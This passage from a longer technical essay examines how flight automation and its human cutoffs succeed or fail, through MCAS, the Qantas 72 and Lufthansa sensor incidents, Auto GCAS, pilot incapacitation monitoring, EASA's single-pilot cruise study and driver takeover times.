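Each protection depends on data, so dropping a protection when its data becomes unreliable makes sense. The pilot then has more to do by hand, often without recent practice. A bigger weakness is that the computers have to detect the failure first. If a false reading passes their checks, the aircraft stays in normal law and every protection keeps using that reading.

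### How MCAS overpowered two crews

Lion Air flight 610 crashed after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs with a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. The FAA (2020) explains that MCAS then moves the stabiliser to push the nose down, which makes the column heavier to pull.

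The original MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes Indonesia's final accident report, which lists this reliance among nine contributing factors. The Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor system failed immediately after take-off.

Once the crew retracted the flaps, the false high reading triggered a nose-down command. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° a second, by up to 2.5°, so a full command lasted about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it and trim back with electric switches on the control wheel. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, and five seconds later it issued another command, regardless of how far the stabiliser had already moved. If a pilot took out 1.5° after each 2.5° command, every round would leave another 1° of nose-down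 trim, and after four rounds the stabiliser would be 4° out of place.

Pulling the column didn't stop MCAS. On a 737, moving the column against a runaway trim motor normally interrupts the motor, but MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing could not let a pull switch it off. The column moves the elevators, and after several MCAS commands the stabiliser was so far out of trim that the elevators alone couldn't counter it.

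Two cutout switches on the centre console could stop MCAS by removing power from the trim motor. The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight used them and continued to their destination. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the problem and handle it with existing procedures. That was a lot to infer from one flight, especially since the crew had help. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) describes a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, who seems to have been crucial in finding the solution. The head of Indonesia's investigation, quoted in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, also said that neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training described MCAS.

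The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but these also disabled the pilots' electric trim, leaving only the hand-turned trim wheels. When the stabiliser is set nose-down and the pilots are pulling the column back, the air puts a heavy load on the screw that moves the stabiliser. The load grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so flying 40% faster nearly doubles it. Easing the column forward makes the wheel easier to turn but lowers the nose, which is frightening near the ground.

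According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the first officer tried to trim by hand and told the captain it wasn't working. The electric trim and MCAS were both live again shortly before the crash. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports four nose-down activations during the flight.

### The redesign of MCAS

Boeing kept MCAS because the aircraft still needed it to meet the rules on control feel, but changed when the system could act and how far it could move the stabiliser.

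| Change | Purpose |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5° | Stop one false sensor from triggering it |
| MCAS activates only once per episode of high angle of attack, and the trim switches no longer reset it | Prevent repeated commands |
| Automatic trim stops at a limit on stabiliser position | Leave the pilot enough elevator movement to control the aircraft with the column |
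| The flight computers check each other's trim commands | Shut down a faulty command without waiting for the pilot |
| Every aircraft warns the crew when the two sensors disagree | Show the crew that the data is suspect |

The disagreement warning was meant to be standard from the start, but it had worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Boeing also separated some of the trim wiring and added or revised eight emergency procedures.

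The 5.5° threshold is a compromise, because the sensors sit on opposite sides of the fuselage and normally differ a little, and a tighter threshold would shut MCAS down when nothing was wrong. Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which is right, so the safe response is to stop using MCAS. If both sensors fail in the same way, the comparison won't detect it, and the pilots then depend on the limits on how often and how far MCAS can act.

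The FAA also required, more broadly, that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Under the original design, the crew had to recognise a runaway stabiliser among several other warnings and reach the right switches before the stabiliser had moved too far.

### Two crews with false data on an Airbus

Qantas 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board when one of its three air-data units began sending brief spikes of false data. The autopilot disconnected, and stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly. Two minutes later the nose dropped abruptly. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft took about two seconds to respond. The dive threw unbelted passengers against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less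 than three minutes later.

The flight computers compared three angle-of-attack readings and normally averaged the first two. If one of those two differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. Spikes 1.2 seconds apart could get past this filter. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, so the failure rate was within the accepted limit for a failure of this severity.

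The crew could switch off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and individual flight computers. They followed the instructions on their display, changing the source of some of their attitude data and restarting one flight computer. They later switched that computer off on advice from the airline's maintenance staff, but the warnings continued. None of these actions isolated the faulty air-data unit, which would have kept producing errors until somebody shut it down. The display had reported a fault only in the part of the unit that measures the aircraft's attitude and motion, not in the part that supplies the angle of attack. The maintenance staff noticed that the fault messages all involved the unit, but they also had conflicting information and didn't recommend switching it off.

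Three seconds after the second dive began, the aircraft went into alternate law without any action by the crew. This removed the high angle-of-attack protection, which may be why there wasn't a third dive. The captain flew by hand using the standby instruments and landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first dive.

The Lufthansa crew eventually found a switch that worked. According to the German investigators' *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015), two of the A321's three angle-of-attack vanes froze in position as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board, and the resulting reading stayed at about 4.5°. The aircraft's angle-of-attack protection takes effect at a lower angle as its Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. By the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, that angle had fallen to 4.2°, below the frozen reading, so the protection activated immediately.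 The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, and it levelled off only after the commander had taken over and pulled the stick fully back.

Once this protection is active, the position of the stick commands an angle of attack. Releasing the stick commands the threshold, which was 4.2° at that moment, and pulling it fully back commands the maximum, which was 5.8°. If the positions in between are proportional, the stick has to be held at

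(4.5 − 4.2) / (5.8 − 4.2) ≈ 0.19

of its backward travel to match the frozen reading and stop the nose from dropping further. Both limits fall as the Mach number rises, so the pilot has to pull harder as the aircraft speeds up. In level flight at a higher speed, the commander was holding about two-thirds of full travel. If the maximum had dropped below 4.5°, even a full pull would have commanded nose-down. A month later, Airbus warned airlines that a full pull might not be enough.

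The crew first reset two flight computers, with no effect. The aircraft had automatically sent all three angle-of-attack readings to the airline's technicians within about seven minutes of the upset. When the crew described the problem, the technicians first suggested turning off air-data unit 3 if necessary, which also changed nothing. Unit 3 had the working vane, and the flight computers had already rejected it because it disagreed with the other two. The technicians then realised that the other two vanes might be frozen and suggested turning off unit 2. The crew did so 55 minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft went into alternate law, the commander could stop pulling, and the autopilot worked again.

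A majority vote among sensors is safe only while most of them are right, and a common cause such as freezing can leave the correct sensor outvoted. The fault on the Lufthansa flight was constant, so after each attempted fix the crew could tell whether it had worked by whether they still had to pull the stick. The Qantas crew had no comparable test because their aircraft's dives came and went without warning. Under Airbus's new emergency procedure, crews facing frozen vanes were to turn off two of the three air-data units, which deliberately puts the aircraft into alternate law. European regulators made the procedure mandatory the day after Airbus issued it.

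### Limits that pilots can and cannot push through

The Lufthansa commander could not override the protection by pulling harder, because it was a hard limit. The Boeing 777 uses soft limits, which make the controls heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit but let a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough go past it.

Hard limits are useful when the crew has missed something. In July 2012, the speed of an Air France A321 fell unnoticed on its approach to Paris. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) records that the protection activated and the aircraft was undamaged. Hard limits also let a pilot avoiding a mountain pull the stick fully back without judging how close the wing is to stalling. The AirAsia co-pilot pulled back in much the same way after the aircraft had lost some of its protections, and the aircraft stalled.

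The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every situation. In February 2001, an A320 was landing at Bilbao in gusty winds when both pilots pulled back to go around. The protection reduced their nose-up command, and the aircraft hit the runway while descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The official cause, quoted in SKYbrary's *A320, Bilbao Spain, 2001*, was a combination of gusts, windshear and stick movements that the designers had not considered. Airbus later changed the software.

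Pilots may also rely on a hard limit that has stopped working. Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* describes a 2008 test flight on which the angle-of-attack system gave false data because of earlier washing and painting. The crew improvised part of the test, and the aircraft stalled too low to recover.

Accident reports can't show which kind of limit is safer overall, because when a protection works, there is often nothing to investigate. Hard limits are easier to justify when the crew can switch them off after a sensor failure. The Lufthansa crew had a way to do this, but no procedure described it.

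### When the aircraft takes control from the pilot

Some US fighters have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. It is meant for pilots who are unconscious, disoriented or too busy to notice the danger. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain.

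The system uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether it will hit the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it acts at the last instant, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. By then an alert pilot would normally have acted, so the system rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. The pilot can override the manoeuvre. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* explains that on the F-35 the system prompts the pilot first, takes over if there is no response, and then returns control to the pilot.

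A student pilot fainted during a high-speed turn in an F-16. Auto GCAS began the recovery, and the student regained consciousness in time to pull harder. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the student later met some of the system's test pilots and engineers.

The highest official count is in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The manufacturer counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither total is dated, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) describes continuing upgrades but gives no new total, so the true number may be higher. The US Navy is also about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.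 Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. If the trials were independent, the failure rate could be as high as about 3 / 1,670, or one in 560, at 95% confidence. Neither this result nor the count of saves measures how often the system pulls up unnecessarily in ordinary service.

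Letting Auto GCAS take control is easier to justify than it was with the original MCAS, because Auto GCAS acts when a crash is otherwise almost certain, and only for a few seconds. But a wrong position or terrain map could still trigger it, so a conscious pilot needs a way to override it.

### Designing a cutoff that works

A cutoff should work even if the faulty computer keeps issuing commands, and the crew should be able to use it without first identifying the faulty component. The 737's cutout switches met both conditions by removing power from the stabiliser motor, but this also disabled the pilots' electric trim. A switch that blocked only the automatic commands would have left the Ethiopian crew an easier way to correct the stabiliser.

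Limiting the automation's authority gives the crew time to find the cutoff. If the pilot can always hold the aircraft level with the column, a wrong diagnosis wastes time and effort but doesn't cause a loss of control. The Lufthansa crew had time for nearly an hour of failed attempts because the commander could still hold the nose up.

The crew also need to see which functions are active and what data those functions are using. After the second dive, the Qantas pilots thought the aircraft was in direct law because the automatic trim had stopped working, but it was in alternate law. The Lufthansa pilots could look up the angle-of-attack readings through a cockpit menu, but the idea came from the technicians.

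Finally, a person must be physically able to do the task by hand once the automation is cut off. After the MAX accidents, the FAA required an analysis and tests of the force needed to turn the trim wheels, and Boeing used a mock-up to measure how much force pilots could apply. The results met the rules up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. A crew fighting a nose-down command may be flying faster than that, so designers should also test the manual task at the speeds and trim settings that the failure can produce.

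## Noticing that the operator in control has stopped coping

Flight computers can compare three sensors and reject the one that disagrees, but they can't check a pilot this way. The first sign of trouble may be something the pilot doesn't do. If the pilot goes silent, somebody else has to decide whether the pilot is concentrating, asleep or having a stroke.

*Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) rates incapacitation, an operator's loss of the ability to perform the task, on two scales, from partial to total and from subtle to obvious. The seizure of the PAL Airlines captain in June 2026 was obvious, so the crew could respond at once. Fatigue, mild depression or a shortage of oxygen may leave a pilot sitting upright, talking and moving the controls, but reacting slowly and judging badly. The hardest case is a confused or obstinate pilot who is still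 physically able, answers when spoken to, and may sincerely deny that anything is wrong.

Medical examinations catch only some of these problems in advance. Between 50% and 70% of in-flight incapacitations come from stomach upsets, headaches, blocked ears and similar conditions that no periodic examination can predict. Examiners also miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots who fear for their licences hide them. An incapacitated pilot may also have no illness to detect. SKYbrary's *Pilot Incapacitation* describes an Indonesian first officer who briefly lost consciousness in 2019 while talking about a relative's health. Investigators found no physical cause and attributed the episode to hyperventilation brought on by stress.

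### How often pilots become incapacitated

The highest published rate is about 500,000 times the lowest, mainly because the rates count different things.

| What the rate counts | Cases per million hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Medical incapacitation of US airline pilots, 1993–98 | 0.45 | FAA study of recorded cases |
| Sudden, complete incapacitation at age 35–44 | 0.001 to 0.06 | Estimate from death and hospital admission rates |
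| Sudden, complete incapacitation at age 55–64 | 0.06 to 1.04 | The same |
| Takeovers from a totally incapacitated colleague | 100 | Survey of 6,300 European pilots, 2023 |
| Takeovers from a subtly incapacitated colleague | 600 | The same survey |

The FAA rate is probably 0.45 incapacitations per million flight hours. Roelen and colleagues give that figure in one chapter but 0.45 per 10 million in their conclusion, and Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) repeat the second version in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*. According to CBS 58, the FAA study found 39 incapacitations in six years. At 0.45 per million hours, those cases imply about 87 million flight hours, or some 1,650 US airliners in the air at any moment. The lower rate would imply about 16,500, which is far too many.

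The survey rates are too high to describe medical emergencies. The pilots who answered had flown 9,306 hours on average, so at 100 cases per million hours, nearly every one of them would have taken over once from a totally incapacitated colleague. The FAA rate implies about one pilot in 240. The questionnaire didn't define subtle incapacitation, and many respondents described colleagues who had simply fallen asleep. Fatigue was the most common type, mentioned in 39% of usable answers. Pilots with an incident to report were probably also more likely to reply. Still, airlines don't systematically report partial incapacitation, so the survey is one of the few sources of evidence that pilots quite often step in for a colleague who is merely tired or unwell.

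Spanish investigators found 287 in-flight incapacitations in a European database for 2019–2024. Without the number of hours flown, that count doesn't give a rate.

### Unanswered calls as a trigger

Under the "Two Communication Rule", a pilot has grounds to suspect subtle incapacitation when a colleague fails to answer two calls properly, or one call if the aircraft has also departed significantly from its standard flight profile. Two such calls also justify taking over from a colleague who is mistaken.

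A missing answer is a sign that the operator may have stopped coping, whether the cause is a stroke, daydreaming or a bad temper. Routine calls, such as altitudes and checklist items, therefore also test a colleague's condition with no extra effort.

Crews in a 1971 simulator study of subtle incapacitation, cited by Roelen and colleagues, took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice it, and averaged 90 seconds. An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute loses 1,050 feet in 90 seconds. That loss is tolerable in the cruise, but on final approach a pilot who waits for a second unanswered call may not have enough height left to recover.

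The rule also works least well when a confused pilot answers fluently, and a colleague then has to rely on other signs. Pilots in the survey reported closed eyes, irrational decisions, restlessness, pallor and sweating. A colleague can combine several of these signs and then ask a question to check the suspicion, which no existing device does well.

### Devices that monitor the operator

| Device | What it measures | What it misses |
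|---|---|---|
| Dead man's switch in a train | Whether the driver operates a pedal or button on time | A driver who presses out of habit, or whose body holds the pedal down |
| Drowsiness monitor in a car | Steering, lane position and speed, sometimes head movement and blinking | A driver who looks alert but isn't attending, or whose eyes the camera can't see |
| Automatic stop in a car | Time since the driver last steered, braked or accelerated | A collapsed driver who is still moving the controls |
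| Activity monitor in an airliner | Time since a pilot last used certain switches | A pilot who presses switches but no longer makes sense |

A train driver has to operate a vigilance switch regularly. If the driver misses a turn, a warning sounds, and if the driver still doesn't respond, the brakes come on. In the 2003 accident at Waterfall in Australia, the foot pedal stayed pressed although the driver was incapacitated. Conscious drivers can also learn to press without thinking, so a response may show little more than that the driver's foot is moving.

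Cars monitor the driving itself for signs of drowsiness, such as drifting within the lane and correcting late. These signs disappear once automation does the steering, and the car then depends more on cameras that monitor the driver's face. Even after the car detects inattention, the driver needs time to take back control.

Trains and some cars stop when the operator becomes unresponsive. An aircraft can't stop, so a cockpit monitor is useful only if it can summon another pilot or start an automatic landing. Boeing's version shows the message "PILOT RESPONSE" when nobody has touched certain switches for a set time. It doesn't operate below 20,000 feet or during a climb. Airbus worked on a similar monitor in the early 2000s, but a study on 28 flights showed that pilots' inputs alone were not enough to identify fatigue. A healthy pilot may have nothing to press for long stretches of a cruise,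 so a short time limit would cause needless alerts, while a longer one would delay the alert to a sleeping pilot.

Body sensors could fill these gaps, but none detects every kind of incapacitation. Talking or moving can disturb heart-rate readings, and sunglasses or changing light can defeat an eye camera. European data protection law also restricts the use of pilots' medical data.

Even a very good monitor would mostly raise false alarms, because real incapacitation is rare. Suppose a monitor catches every case and gives a false alarm only once in 10,000 flight hours. At the FAA's rate of incapacitation, a million hours would produce 100 false alarms and 0.45 real ones, or about 220 false alarms for each real one. A pilot woken by the alarm would have good reason to think it was false.

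How reliable the monitor has to be depends on what it is meant to detect. Roelen and colleagues class a failure to detect an incapacitated lone pilot as "major", a category that certification rules allow at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. If that limit applies to undetected cases, total medical incapacitation is rare enough that the limit would be met without a monitor. But they also want the monitor to detect severe fatigue. If the survey's figure of 600 takeovers per million hours is roughly right, the monitor could miss at most one case in 60 and stay within the limit.

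Simons, who co-wrote that report, takes a graver view in a later commentary, *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025). It states that sudden loss of consciousness in a lone pilot might be catastrophic, because the pilot may be unable to call for help. The limit is far stricter for catastrophic failures. The commentary's classification seems safer for a cockpit without a dependable monitor, since the flight would then depend entirely on the autopilot.

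### Lufthansa 1140

On 17 February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa A321 was locked out of the cockpit while the only other pilot on board was inside. *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2025), by Spain's accident investigation body, CIAIAC, gives a timeline from the flight recorders.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:31:30 | The door closes behind the captain |
| 10:32:06 | The voice recorder picks up sounds of the co-pilot's sudden incapacitation |
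| 10:32:15 | The co-pilot switches off one of the seven flight control computers |
| 10:32:19 | The co-pilot presses hard on the right rudder pedal |
| 10:34:51 | An air traffic controller begins three calls, all unanswered |
| 10:39 | The captain returns and tries the door |
| 10:42 | The captain takes control |

The co-pilot had talked normally about the weather just before the captain left. A neurological condition, unknown to him and missed at his medical examination, incapacitated him 36 seconds after the door closed. He had completed training that month on what to do if the other pilot became incapacitated.

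During the next 46 seconds, his involuntary movements set off two of the aircraft's main warnings and changed the mode of the weather radar. The force on the rudder pedal reached 488 newtons, about the weight of a 50 kg mass. Dieter Scholz, in a comment on a copy of CIAIAC's report, notes that a force in this range can disconnect the autopilot. The autopilot stayed engaged and held the flight path. A monitor that counted switch presses might well have recorded him as unusually active.

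The controller's three unanswered calls should have raised an alarm, but another Lufthansa aircraft contacted the next sector at about the same time, and the controller mistook it for the one that hadn't replied. An unanswered call reliably triggers an alarm only if the caller has no other easy explanation for the silence.

The captain also assumed an innocent explanation, that he had mistyped the code or the co-pilot was busy. He tried the standard code five times before he used the emergency one. The delay at the door accounts for about three of the ten minutes without a pilot. For the other seven, the captain was outside the cockpit and had no idea that anything was wrong.

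A second person in the cockpit could have shortened both delays by raising the alarm at once and opening the door. CIAIAC concluded that the incident showed the benefit of having another authorised person there whenever a pilot leaves, and made a safety recommendation to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on this point. According to AirlineGeeks, Lufthansa once required a cabin crew member to stay on the flight deck while a pilot was away, but later changed the procedure. *Single Pilot Operations?*, a comment from Malta's accident investigators (BAAI), also favours having two people in the cockpit, on the grounds that medical examinations can't eliminate the risk.

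### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit of an A320 on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The Lufthansa door has such a lock. When someone enters the emergency code, a loud signal sounds in the cockpit, and the door unlocks after a delay unless somebody inside moves a switch to "LOCK". This lets the crew reach a collapsed pilot, who can't refuse entry. It also lets the pilots keep out a hijacker who has forced the code out of a crew member. It doesn't protect against a threat from the person at the switch, as happened at Germanwings.

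The Lufthansa captain could count on the timer only because the co-pilot hadn't touched the door's lock switch. Scholz points out that the radar switch the co-pilot did move is just in front of the door panel, so he could have locked the door by accident, with the same effect as deliberately refusing to let the captain in.

No setting of the lock handles all three cases. If the emergency code always worked, the Germanwings captain could have got in, but so could a hijacker who had obtained it. Keeping a second person in the cockpit usually avoids that choice, because somebody inside can open the door. It protects less well against a determined pilot, who may overpower a cabin crew member or act before that person understands what is happening.

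### Flying the cruise with one pilot asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls for much of the cruise, rather than just for toilet breaks. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", two pilots would handle take-off and landing, and in between one would fly while the other slept. Long flights that now carry three or four pilots could then need only two.

EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. The Dutch and German aerospace centres did much of the work. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines literature reviews, interviews with industry, the pilot survey and two simulator experiments. The researchers described how two pilots deal with events such as a fuel leak, a fire or bad weather, then examined what changes when one of them is asleep.

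Each rest segment would last 120 to 150 minutes. The experiments used 150 minutes, counted from when the resting pilot left the flight deck until that pilot was back, awake and briefed. Current European guidance already allows pilots to nap in their seats, but only for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before they may take control.

The recovery period allows for sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor performance that can follow waking. Earlier studies suggest it can last up to 35 minutes. Allowing 35 minutes for recovery leaves at most 115 minutes of a 150-minute segment for falling asleep, sleeping and the briefing. Pilots in the survey estimated that their own sleep inertia lasted 17 minutes on average, with answers ranging from a few seconds to two hours. However, people tend to think they are fit before they are.

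#### The experiment on sleep and fatigue

*Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting* (Ferraiuolo, 2024) records the plans for the experiments. The researchers expected about ten crews in each. For the sleep experiment, the pilots would report at midnight and enter an A320 simulator between five and six in the morning, tired enough that they might fall asleep. The resting pilot would lie in a cockpit seat reclined into a bed.

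The results showed no effect of sleep inertia on how crews performed after an interrupted rest. Crews also handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. This is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. The resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, though for less than three minutes, so nobody had to go straight from sleep to a fire. The sample was also small. If grogginess made one crew in ten mishandle the emergency, ten crews would still show no failure with probability

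0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about one time in three. The earlier studies have a different weakness. They tested healthy adults in laboratories, none of them pilots, on tasks that don't translate easily to flying.

The crews reported that it was hard to work together again. The returning pilot had just woken up and had missed a long stretch of the flight. The researchers hadn't given the crews a set procedure for the briefing, so a good one might remove part of the difficulty.

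In 80% of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the segment. Those who stayed awake to fly were bored throughout, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. A colleague in the next seat would probably notice a pilot nodding off, but in this concept the other pilot is resting in bed.

#### The experiment on failures

In the other experiment, lone pilots in an A350 simulator handled normal flying and a series of problems. When a passenger fell ill, pilots who called their colleague back early had a lower workload than those who waited. One pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the mistake was discovered only after the colleague returned and the two reviewed the decision. A complex system failure gave some pilots a high workload, and pilots could complete the recovery alone only if the autopilot was working.

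Most participants also struggled to keep to the fixed recovery period. Several called it artificial, particularly when the captain was the one waking up. A captain would probably not sit quietly for half an hour while a less experienced colleague dealt with a failure.

The experiments didn't simulate incapacitation itself, because that would have needed an actor. At the workshop, Juan Carlos Lozano of IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, asked how the project could then judge the risk. The researchers answered that they had relied on the literature and that ten crews were too few to give statistically meaningful results anyway.

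#### If the lone pilot collapses

Cabin crew could check on the pilot, for example every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the next check would come after 7.5 minutes on average, five times the delay in the 1971 study. A cargo flight may have no cabin crew. Once somebody raises the alarm, the sleeping pilot has to wake, reach the cockpit, make sure the collapsed pilot can't obstruct the controls, and find out what the aircraft is doing.

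Until then, the aircraft has to operate safely on its own. Roelen and colleagues conclude that it would need an autopilot that keeps working after other systems fail. It would also have to descend automatically after losing cabin pressure, avoid other aircraft and deal with fires. Above 35,000 feet, a sudden loss of pressure leaves people about 15 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask.

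A more ordinary difficulty is that pilots need toilet breaks. For healthy pilots, the average interval between them is a little over two hours, about the length of a segment. A lone pilot who can't wait is effectively unavailable, and the replacement may still be groggy.

### EASA's conclusion and the dispute over it

EASA concluded that, with current cockpit design and within the limits of the research, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Its main concerns were the monitoring of incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checking and physiological needs. Those who want to change the present rule still have to prove equivalent safety, but EASA did not find that the concept is unsafe.

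The manufacturers argue that automation already does much of the work in the cruise, and that better aircraft systems, procedures and training can make up for the missing pilot. They told the researchers that the new aircraft would monitor the pilot but didn't explain how. Zon and Roelen couldn't credit safeguards they hadn't been shown, so a future cockpit might perform better than the one they assessed.

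Pilot unions, among them ALPA in the United States and the European Cockpit Association, oppose taking the second pilot away from the controls. They have an obvious interest in pilots' jobs, but the medical objections don't depend on it. Simons and colleagues point out that aviation medicine currently assumes a second pilot. Under the "1% rule", a pilot may have a medical risk of up to 1% a year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is

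0.01 / 8,760 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The rule is based on the assumption that a two-pilot crew reduces the danger a thousandfold, to about one in a billion per hour. Without the second pilot, regulators would need another way to decide who is fit to fly. Existing European rules would also exclude pilots over 60 and those whose medical certificates require a qualified co-pilot.

EASA now plans to develop alertness and incapacitation monitoring for cockpits with two pilots at the controls, and to consider smaller crews only if the technology is shown to help there. This order is sensible because the other pilot can take over when the monitor misses a problem, and airlines can count the misses.

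### Emergency autoland as a backup operator

Many small aircraft have no second pilot. The avionics company Garmin makes an emergency autoland system for some of them that can divert to a nearby airport and land without the pilot's help. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and Roelen and colleagues note that it can also start when the pilot has stopped interacting with the aircraft and its avionics. A pilot who is able to fly can cancel it with the autopilot disconnect button.

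The passenger's button avoids much of the detection problem. A passenger doesn't need to know how to fly, or what is wrong with the pilot, to see that the pilot has collapsed. Automatic activation is for flights where nobody else is on board or nobody reacts. Like any other activity monitor, it may not detect that the pilot needs help if the pilot's arm keeps knocking against a switch.

Autoland's designers can let it activate on fairly weak evidence, because a false activation does little harm if the pilot is well enough to cancel it, while missing a real collapse could kill everyone on board. Autoland can therefore tolerate more false alarms than a monitor that wakes a sleeping colleague each time.

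The cancel button is harder to design. A healthy pilot needs to regain control with one quick press, perhaps to avoid another aircraft. But a pilot having a seizure might press the same button by accident, as the Lufthansa co-pilot switched off a flight computer, and a pilot short of oxygen might press it firmly believing that nothing is wrong. Requiring a second deliberate action to confirm the cancellation would stop most accidental presses but would delay the healthy pilot. It would do little to stop the pilot short of oxygen, who could just as easily confirm the cancellation.

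## Setting the time allowed for a takeover

Asking a pilot to confirm the cancellation of an automatic landing costs a second or two. Whether that delay matters depends on the time budget, which is the time between the first sign that someone needs to take over and the moment when it is too late. A takeover can succeed only if

time budget > time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time to stabilise.

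The left side depends on how far ahead the sensors can detect a problem, how fast the vehicle is approaching it and what the automation does in the meantime, while the right side depends on the person. In the hard landing at Kos, the available time of about three seconds was too short even for an experienced examiner.

People don't always take these steps one after another. A frightened driver may brake before understanding why, which makes the response faster but may leave the car harder to steady. Designers should still allow enough time for all the steps, because a driver who skips one may have to make up for it later.

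Most of the measurements come from conditionally automated driving, in which the car drives itself and the driver may watch a film but has to take over on request.

### Why the first touch is not yet control

Researchers don't agree on when a takeover ends. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles in the journal *Human Factors*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) measure the takeover from the request to the driver's first conscious input. The usual test for that input is whether the driver has turned the steering wheel by more than 2° or pressed the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. Other researchers end the measurement earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel.

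A driver can pass either test and still hit the obstacle. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to prevent a collision. It also cites two studies in which drivers had almost no chance of stabilising the car in some situations. The researchers recommended that the car stop by itself in such cases, without asking the driver to take over.

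*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) separates looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to control the car. These develop at different rates. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The glance may mean that the driver has understood the roadworks or is only doing as asked.

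Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured how long drivers took to reach steady control. In a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, 37 drivers travelled along a motorway at about 70 mph. In one version, the automation switched off every six minutes. In the other, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Either way, the driver had to drive by hand for at least a minute.

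For roughly the first ten seconds, the drivers made few steering corrections. They then made many in quick succession, and the car wandered more within its lane. Their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 1.25 km in 40 seconds.

Merat and colleagues take the small number of corrections in the first ten seconds to mean that the drivers had not yet resumed control. But the automation had been holding the car in the middle of its lane on gentle curves, so there may have been little to correct at first. The later burst of corrections is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that drivers are still adjusting well after the takeover would count as complete by any of the usual tests.

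Drivers also looked at the road more steadily when the automation switched off on schedule. When it switched off because they were looking away, their gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. Predictability may explain the difference, but drivers in the second case were also already distracted when the automation switched off, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

Not every takeover needs 40 seconds. A driver can brake for a stopped lorry long before meeting the demanding standard of steady lane-keeping. The 40 seconds matter more when the driver has to change lanes in traffic or deal with a second hazard soon after the first.

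### How long drivers take to respond

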